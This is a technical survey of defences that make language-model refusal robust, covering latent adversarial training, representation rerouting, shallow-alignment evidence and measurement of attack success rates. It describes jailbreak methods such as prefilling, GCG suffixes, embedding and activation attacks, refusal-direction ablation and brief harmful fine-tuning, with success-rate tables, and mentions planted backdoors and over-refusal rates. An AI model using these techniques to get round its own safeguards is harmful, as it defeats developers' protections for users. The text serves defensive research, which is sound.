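# Latent adversarial training and representation rerouting as ways to make refusal in language models deep

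## Refusal training, jailbreaks and how robustness is measured

Companies that release large language models fine-tune them to decline harmful requests, such as help with a phishing campaign. This refusal training mostly works on plain requests but fails, often badly, when someone disguises the request, pads it with strange text or interferes with the model in some other way. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes a refusal-trained model comply with a harmful request.

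Developers can collect jailbreaks and train models to resist them, but attackers keep finding new ones. Researchers have therefore tried training on the vectors that a model computes internally. In latent adversarial training, an adversary perturbs those vectors while the model learns to behave well anyway. Representation rerouting, the main method in a family called circuit breakers, trains the model so that the vectors accompanying harmful output point away from their directions in the original model. Both methods stem from a suspicion that ordinary refusal is shallow, meaning that it blocks harmful output but leaves the capability to produce it intact.

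### From tokens to activations

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual architecture, the decoder-only transformer, as a running sum. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, the token's embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer adds two terms to it:

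$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term uses the vectors at the same and earlier positions, while the feed-forward term depends only on the vector at position $i$. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final position's vector into one score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

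The vectors along the way are the model's activations, or representations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), built on the LLaMA design, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a 300-token prompt produces about 39 million numbers in the stream.

Embeddings and activations are continuous, unlike tokens, so one can change them by any small amount and use gradients to find the direction. The model processes each position using all the earlier ones, so the opening words of an answer affect everything it writes afterwards, regardless of who wrote them.

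### What refusal training adds

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it gets. Developers then fine-tune it, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback or with direct preference optimisation, both of which use judgements about which of two answers is better. Defence research often uses a barer version. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, based theirs on two loss terms from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*:

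$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big)$$

The function $f_\theta$ gives the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a string after the prompt $x$. The "toward" loss shrinks as a refusal becomes more likely, and the "away" loss shrinks as the harmful text $t$ becomes less likely. Both losses depend only on output probabilities and don't constrain how the model computes them, so the model can learn to refuse while its ability to produce the harmful text remains unchanged.

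Refusal training also has to include harmless conversations. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, note that a model fine-tuned only on harmful prompts soon refuses everything. When they also trained a model away from harmful answers, it ended up repeating one token in response to almost any prompt, even though only a twentieth of the training prompts were harmful. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own, because a broken model also gives few harmful answers.

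### What the attacker can touch

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those who see only the generated text, those who also see the model's output scores, and "white-box" attackers, who have the weights, internal states and gradients. Defences that act on activations need a finer division. The percentages below come from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and give the share of harmful requests on which attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with ordinary refusal training.

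| What the attacker controls | Where that is realistic | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of chat messages | Any model | 12.4% for plain requests, 18.7% when another language model rewrites them (the PAIR attack) |
| The opening of the model's answer as well (prefilling) | Hosted models whose provider permits it; all open-weight models | 84.9% |
| Any sequence of real tokens, chosen with the help of gradients | Open-weight models; hosted ones only if the result transfers | 44.5% |
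| Continuous vectors in place of token embeddings | Open-weight models | 80.4% |
| Activations inside the network | Open-weight models | 91.2% |
| The weights themselves | Open-weight models | Not part of the comparison |

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and outsiders reach it through a chat window or a programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model and do everything in the table. However, attacks that needed more access were not always more successful. Prefilling requires no optimisation, yet it succeeded almost twice as often as a gradient-guided search over tokens.

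Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model", which is fair for a hosted model. The attack is quite feasible on an open-weight model, but it may be pointless because, as Jain and colleagues observe, someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and then needs no jailbreak. Embedding and activation attacks are more useful for diagnosis. If a modest change to some vectors brings the harmful answer back, training had not removed the model's ability to give it.

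### Adversarial training and its price

The standard defence in machine learning is to attack the model during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for image classifiers as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The pair $(x, y)$ is an input with its correct label, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is a perturbation from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, for example all changes too small to notice. In the inner maximisation, an attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The trainer then adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation, which is the outer minimisation. To solve the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly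 takes a step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the result has left $\mathcal{S}$, moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

If the loss is small at the true maximum, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ can succeed. This guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$, and in practice it depends on how well the search finds the maximum. The guarantee was also hard to attain, as the team's network for small colour photographs kept only 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tested.

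For images, the inner search takes only one to five gradient computations, according to Jain and colleagues. Text has no equivalent of $x + \delta$, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are around $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens.

The best-known method for searching that space is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It looks for a suffix, usually gibberish, that can be added to a harmful request to make the model as likely as possible to begin its reply compliantly. At each step, the search uses gradients to estimate roughly which token swaps might help, tests a batch of them on the model, and keeps the best one. Nasr and colleagues give the usual setting as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000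 runs of the model for one short suffix. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier.

An attacker may need to optimise a suffix only once and can then reuse it. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and found that they also worked on hosted ones. The suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of harmful requests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% for Claude. A trainer has to repeat the optimisation because the model keeps changing. Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on attack prompts that people had written by hand, but GCG suffixes still succeeded 95 to 96% of the time, compared with 96% without the extra training.

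Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues published alongside HarmBench, was the first serious attempt to run GCG inside the training loop. Optimising a single attack prompt took 20 minutes on one high-end GPU, so optimising eight new prompts for each of 500 weight updates would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each update it draws eight of them, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and applies the "toward" and "away" losses along with ordinary training on harmless chat. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

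Against GCG it worked. The success rate fell to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with a reputation for refusing. Against attacks that looked less like GCG the gains were smaller, as Mazeika and colleagues reported themselves. Zou and colleagues, in the circuit-breaker paper, later measured how uneven the protection was:

| Attack | Mistral-7B-Instruct, refusal-trained | Mistral-7B with R2D2 |
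|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Continuous embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% |

R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral, so the two models differ in more than the adversarial training, and the columns do not isolate its effect. Still, we would expect a drop to 7.8% on the attack used in training and a drop of only ten points on paraphrased requests if the guarantee holds only within $\mathcal{S}$. We call this explanation of jailbreaks the coverage gap: the training examples do not cover the kinds of input that attackers use.

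R2D2 also reduced the model's quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, Mazeika and colleagues scored the R2D2 model at 6.0 and Mistral's own chat version at 6.5. The circuit-breaker paper gives that chat version 7.6, which would make the loss about three times as large. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated that R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while their own method, which perturbs continuous vectors, needed nine times as many.

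### What an attack success rate counts

Each of these percentages is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Measuring an ASR involves several choices that this definition leaves unspecified.

HarmBench was an effort to standardise how attack success rates (ASRs) are measured. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and uses a fine-tuned Llama 2 model to label each answer as a success or a failure. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of the answers at 512 tokens because they found that this setting alone could move ASRs in earlier work by up to 30%. The benchmark remains in use, and Nasr and colleagues ran their jailbreak tests on it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also covers it among its benchmarks.

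The HarmBench judge counts a clear attempt as a success, even if the code in the answer would not run. That suits a study of willingness. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know whether an attacker gets anything useful. They had tried to reproduce a published jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and claimed 43% success on GPT-4, and had found the answers mostly vacuous. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden questions with checkable answers and a graded score:

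$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The refusal term is 0 or 1, and the two quality ratings range from 0 to 1. A fluent answer with no content scores about as low as a refusal. To check the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers. Searching answers for refusal phrases, a common method at the time, overrated the harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges were each off by about 0.01 on average.

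An average like that can mislead when the model under test almost never complies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR in terms of the true success rate $\alpha$, the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR):

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have $\alpha = 0.5$ and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it errs in different directions, so the measured ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46. For a hardened model, the second term is the larger one. Suppose that attacks truly succeed 1% of the time and that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured ASR is then 5.9%, most of it from harmless answers wrongly flagged. The StrongREJECT judge had matched human raters very well,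 but when Sheshadri and colleagues read transcripts by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the successes it reported were false. The rarity of true successes probably explains this discrepancy. A difference between defences with measured ASRs of 2% and 5% deserves little weight unless someone has read the answers.

The number of attempts matters even more. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, that is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, which had reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The paper scored its own attack on the most promising of 392 answers per request, but scored GCG on a single answer.

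They also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output highly random, and got a harmful answer to 83% of them. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88%. Some of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on dating apps), so the 83% overstates the danger, but the result still casts doubt on the ranking of jailbreaks. HarmBench uses only the model's most likely answer to each attack prompt, so its figures may understate what a persistent user could get from a chat service that samples its replies.

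Measured robustness also depends on how much effort goes into each attempt. Many papers test a defence against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run GCG with its default settings. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most of which had reported ASRs near zero, and designed adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences were meant to stop instructions hidden in a document from hijacking an AI assistant. Against these two, the standard test attacks had ASRs as low as 1%, while an adaptive search had ASRs above 95%.

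Researchers disagree about how much effort a fair test should allow the attacker. Jain and colleagues would cap the attacker's computation, arguing that a defence has practical value if it makes attacks require much more computation. Nasr and colleagues accept only the kind of cap used in cryptography, and do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. A company guarding a hosted model might reasonably side with Jain and colleagues. The uncapped test is the right one for finding out whether training has removed a capability or only hidden it, because a capability that reappears after a day of searching was still in the model.

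## The hypothesis that refusal is shallow

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave a measurable form to the suspicion that refusal training only hides a capability. They call a model's safety alignment shallow if training changed the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, enough to start a refusal. A deeply aligned model could recover even after starting a harmful answer.

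### The first few tokens

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times \pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's output distribution, $h_1$ is the first token of the answer, and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product zero by making only the first factor zero. The second factor can stay at 1, so anyone who makes the answer start with $h_1$ gets the rest of it.

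To find out whether real models look like this, Qi and colleagues compared chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models behind them. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and fed these answers to both versions of each model. At every position $k$ they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

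$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. The curve alone isn't conclusive, because earlier work cited in the paper had found a similar decline outside safety. The experiments that controlled the opening of the answer are stronger evidence.

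With no required opening, the base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. Forcing the answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal seldom go on to help. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such an opening likely, and the chat models depend on stock openings. On HEx-PHI, 96.1% of the answers from Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

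In the reverse experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat's response was prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and the model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. The usual training methods rarely penalise the model for what it would write after a harmful opening. People don't write example refusals that start by helping, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers to harmful requests, which soon nearly all open with a refusal.

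To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues then collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to switch to the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. They set $k$ to zero half the time and otherwise drew it at random between 1 and 100. The training also included harmless instructions, which carried four-fifths of the weight in the loss.

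| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training reduced answer quality only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training. However, every prefill in the table is shorter than the 100 tokens the training covered, and GCG suffixes, which the training did not include, still worked half as often as before.

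Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefills by putting 500 tokens of harmful text into the model's answer and looking for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four benchmarks, while a version with recovery training refused 47 to 61% of the time. Even Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger hosted model, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training moves the point of failure further into the answer.

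Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, inserted a short harmful span in the middle of a refusal and found that the model could continue with harmful text, even when the refusal had already gone on for some time. They argue that a model must be able to break off harmful text wherever it occurs, an ability that counting protected tokens from the start doesn't measure.

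### Three senses of depth

Qi and colleagues mention that safety may have more than one kind of depth. Claims about deep refusal mix up at least three, and a defence can do well on one and badly on another:

- Depth along the output is how far into an answer the model can still turn to a refusal. Longer prefills test it.
- Breadth of the mechanism is how much of the model's internal computation an attacker has to disable before refusals stop.
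- Removal means that the model has lost the ability to produce the harmful content. If it has only learned not to use that ability, the capability is suppressed.

Recovery training aims to make refusal persist further into the output. It doesn't necessarily broaden the mechanism behind refusal, and its loss doesn't require the model to forget anything.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how narrow the mechanism can be. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer, and for each of the template tokens between the instruction and the answer, they averaged the residual-stream activations over each set and took the difference:

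$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

This gave many candidate vectors per model, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. Its direction $\hat r$ is the refusal direction. To test what it does, they removed the component along $\hat r$ from every activation $x$, at all layers and positions:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

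The models then largely stopped refusing. Adding $r$ to the activations at one layer had the opposite effect, and made one model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Refusal depended surprisingly heavily on one dimension of a residual stream that has thousands.

The models' other abilities changed little. With the change written into its weights, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. Its score on TruthfulQA fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, perhaps because that test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. These results are what one would expect if refusal were a separate component that suppresses a capability.

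One exception was Llama 2 7B Chat with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On HarmBench, the edited model gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of requests with that prompt and 79.9% without it, while the edited Qwen models did so for 78 to 84%. Arditi and colleagues investigated the effect of the prompt but could not explain it by the safety wording alone.

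"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also examines how one adversarial suffix works in a small Qwen model. In the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction, the suffix drew attention away from the harmful instruction and onto itself. Activity along the direction dropped to about the level seen for harmless requests. This suggests that, once someone has found such a suffix, they can suppress the refusal direction through the prompt, without access to activations, although the evidence comes from a single suffix on a single model.

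Later work has qualified the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over missing abilities and unclear requests, and finds that the directions differ. Adding any of them has much the same effect, but ablation leaves several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. One direction is thus enough to switch off most refusals in many models, although refusal involves more than that direction. This makes the direction an obvious target for adversarial training and a way to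 check whether a defence has broadened the mechanism behind refusal.

The clearest evidence that refusal training does not remove harmful knowledge is how quickly fine-tuning brings harmful answers back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates. Six updates can hardly have taught the model what it was now explaining, so it must already have had the knowledge. When they repeated the attack with a penalty that kept the first five output tokens close to the original model's, only 4.6% of the answers were harmful, against 88.9% without the penalty. Much of the fine-tuning's effect evidently came from changing how answers begin.

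### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model that continues writing harmful text after a prefill may have failed to detect that the text is harmful, or may have detected this without refusing. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. In chat models, a few special tokens called the assistant header mark the start of the model's turn. Inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often restored the refusal. A defence that inserts it every 100 tokens and checks the next 20 tokens for a refusal required no training and raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens from nearly zero to between 79 and 94%.

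They then trained a logistic regression to tell harmful from harmless conversations using only the activations at the inserted header. It was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, and more accurate than a classifier applied to the last token of the answer. Used as an alarm, it caught almost every harmful prefill of up to 2,500 tokens. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate of a recovery-trained Gemma from 90% to 10% at a depth of 100 tokens, but the alarm still caught more than 99% of harmful prefills after 1,000 steps.

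Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models have an innate sense of harmfulness that shallow alignment leaves unused. The inserted headers are better evidence for this than the classifier, because they change what the model does. A classifier trained on 30,000 labelled conversations could succeed by detecting the subject matter, which a model might represent without any refusal training. The headers also fit Qi and colleagues' account, because a header puts the model back at the start of a turn, where refusal training had its effect. Refusal in these models seems to be tied to the start of a turn, although the information needed for it is available throughout.

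A defender might therefore not need to spread refusal over the whole answer. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the concentration of refusal at the start. Its models first write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the decision in the last turn if it matches the conversation's known label, so training needs no judge. On five multi-turn benchmarks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B.

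Ma and colleagues checked that the decision controls the reply. When they inserted a decision to refuse, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time, much as base models do after a refusal prefix. When they inserted a decision to comply, the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained ones remained much safer than them, so training had also affected the reply. The protection faded when they prefilled harmful text after the decision to refuse. On longer prefills, the trained Qwen3 8B model was no safer than the untrained one.

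The approach therefore remains shallow along the output by design, and is meant for services where users control only their own messages. That may be acceptable for such services. A greater concern is that the test conversations were scripted in advance and did not adapt to the defence. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but the Llama model's over-refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% on the XSB benchmark and doubled to 20.4% on XSTest.

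### Two explanations of jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (2023) traces the failures of safety training to two causes, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. The coverage-gap explanation and the view that weakness is intrinsic to learned refusal start from these causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) takes up both causes and notes that the specific reasons for the failures are still poorly understood.

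The coverage-gap explanation attributes the failures of refusal entirely to its training data, which covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining does. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) gives the example of Base64, a text encoding that some models can read but that rarely occurs in safety data. The model understands the encoded request but hasn't been trained to refuse requests in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the idea by combining attacks that the model resists individually. The explanation can also account for Qi and colleagues' results. Prefilling worked because refusal data contained no answers that began harmfully, and adding 256 suitable examples mostly stopped it at the lengths they covered.

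The intrinsic explanation holds that better data will not be enough. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can always look for a prompt that sets the first aim against the second. Lyu and colleagues add an argument about how refusal is learned. Suppose that, some way into a refusal, the base model already gives the next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Let $z$ be the scores that go into the softmax, $p$ the resulting probabilities and $A$ the matrix of derivatives of $p$ with respect to $z$. They prove that $\lVert A\rVert_F^2 < 2\varepsilon$. If the derivatives of $z$ with respect to the weights $\theta$ have a norm of at most $C$, the chain rule gives

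$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p \rVert_F \;\le\; \lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert\nabla_\theta z\rVert_F \;<\; C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

Most of the learning therefore happens in the opening tokens of a refusal, and later tokens barely change the weights. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also derives from the structure of the loss that learning concentrates on early tokens, and claims that this affects every common alignment method.

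This proof provides limited support. It requires near-certain predictions, whereas Lyu and colleagues defend probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound on $A$ is uninformative because every distribution satisfies it. Another limitation is that the argument applies to ordinary refusals, where the base model already gives the continuation high probability. A recovery example trains the model to refuse at a point where it predicts further harmful text, so the gradient there can be large. This may explain why so few examples were enough. If so, the property would come from the standard way of training refusal and not from language models as such.

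A more durable version of the intrinsic explanation is that refusal training suppresses a capability instead of removing it. Training that scores only behaviour favours whichever change is easiest to learn that produces refusals, and blocking a capability is easier to learn than removing it. More examples extend the block to more requests but leave the capability in place. The refusal direction and the six-update fine-tuning attack are both what one would expect from suppression, but they come from models with ordinary refusal training, so they cannot show that every method only suppresses capabilities.

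### What each explanation predicts for training on activations

Suppose a request has activations $a$ and a jailbroken version of it has activations $a + \delta$. If $\mathcal{S}$ is now a set of perturbations to activations, the guarantee of adversarial training covers any jailbreak whose $\delta$ lies in $\mathcal{S}$, however it is worded. The coverage gap therefore predicts that training on activations will carry over to attacks that look nothing like the training prompts. Wider perturbations and better searches should keep reducing the number of attacks that still work.

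If refusal is a gate, latent adversarial training can strengthen it, but the method still rewards the model for its outputs and does nothing in particular to remove the capability behind the gate. A thorough search should then find another way past it, most easily through the embeddings or activations. There is a stronger case that representation rerouting removes the capability, because it alters the activations that accompany the harmful output itself. But it could also leave the capability in place if the model learns to detect harmful output and reroutes only when it detects some, in which case an attack would have to avoid detection.

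| Possible result | If the problem is coverage | If refusal is a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks absent from training mostly fail | Expected | Expected if the gate is wide |
| An adaptive attack outside $\mathcal{S}$ succeeds | Expected | Expected |
| A harder search inside $\mathcal{S}$ succeeds | Only if the search in training was weak | Expected |
| Training on a wider $\mathcal{S}$ | Leaves fewer successful attacks | Moves success to other attacks |
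| Brief fine-tuning restores harmful answers | No prediction | Expected |
| Ablating one direction stops refusals | No prediction | Expected if the gate is narrow |

Most papers on defences report results against standard jailbreaks, and most papers on breaking defences report a successful adaptive attack. Both explanations are consistent with both results, so more papers of either kind can appear without settling which explanation is right. Harder searches inside $\mathcal{S}$ and repeated widening of the training are more informative, provided that someone also checks how well the original search worked. Fine-tuning and ablation test more directly whether the capability is still there, but a defence that fails those tests could still protect a hosted model whose users can't access its weights or activations.

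## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues to a model's activations, the vectors it computes from the prompt. The adversary changes these activations and leaves the prompt as it is, while the trainer adjusts the weights until the model refuses anyway. Because activations are continuous, LAT avoids the search over tokens that made R2D2 so compute-intensive. Researchers had tried the idea on image classifiers by 2018, and Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn discussed it in posts between 2019 and 2022.

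### One update, step by step

Choose a layer and split the model there. The part before the split, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt $x$ into activations $h$, and the part after it, $g_\theta$, turns activations into probabilities for the answer. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the prompt through $f_\theta$ to get $h$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and look for a perturbation $\delta$, of length at most $\varepsilon$, that makes $g_\theta(h+\delta)$ behave as badly as possible.
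3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and change the weights so that the perturbed model behaves well.

The search in step 2 is projected gradient descent. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is a loss that falls as the model behaves worse and $\eta$ is a step size, the adversary repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta - \eta\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big), \qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\Big)$$

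where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shrinks any perturbation that has grown too long.

A two-dimensional example shows what this requires of the model. Suppose the activation is $h = (0.4, 0.2)$, the layers after it are a single readout $w = (3, 4)$, and the model refuses whenever the margin $w\cdot h$ is positive. The margin is $3\times0.4 + 4\times0.2 = 2.0$, so the model refuses. The margin falls fastest in the direction $-w$, so the worst perturbation of length 0.5 is $\delta = (-0.3, -0.4)$. Since $w$ has length 5, this perturbation lowers the margin by $0.5\times5 = 2.5$, to $-0.5$, and the model complies. Gradient descent with steps of length 0.2 finds the same point. The third step makes $\delta$ 0.6 long, and the projection scales it back to 0.5.

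For any readout, the worst-case margin over the ball is $w\cdot h - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, so training has to push the original margin above 2.5. Moving the activation to $(0.6, 0.3)$ would raise it to 3.0, which the adversary could reduce only to 0.5. Doubling $w$ would not help, because it also doubles the adversary's effect. Doubling $h$ would work, but a model can do that without learning anything about harm. The radius $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only relative to the usual size of the activations, which is one reason it is hard to choose.

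In a real network the gradient changes as $\delta$ changes, so the adversary needs several steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the full settings of a reimplementation: a radius of 6.0, 16 descent steps to find each attack, four weight updates against it, and 500 training steps in total. The updates change only small added matrices (LoRA adapters), not the original weights.

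The search matters because random perturbations are weak. In a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given $w$, so it moves a linear readout about 64 times less than the worst direction does. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) nevertheless adds random perturbations to selected hidden layers for only 20 training steps, then interpolates between the trained and original weights. This avoids the inner search, but the model is no longer trained against anything close to the worst-case perturbation.

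### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted adversary, which only tries to spoil the desired answer $y$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

"Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training" uses perturbations to stand in for failures that developers have not foreseen, including new jailbreaks and backdoors (behaviours that someone plants in a model and activates with a secret trigger). Its concern is not attackers who can reach the activations. The method perturbs one fairly early layer, the fourth of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat. It also clips the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the adversary out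 of regions that the model never uses.

Casper and colleagues found that the results varied a lot by task. On images, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. On Llama 2, LAT did at least as well as training on perturbed embeddings at making the model forget harmful text. With planted backdoors, the better method depended on the fine-tuning dataset, and some settings of either method made the backdoor more entrenched. LAT was also less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They didn't test jailbreaks.

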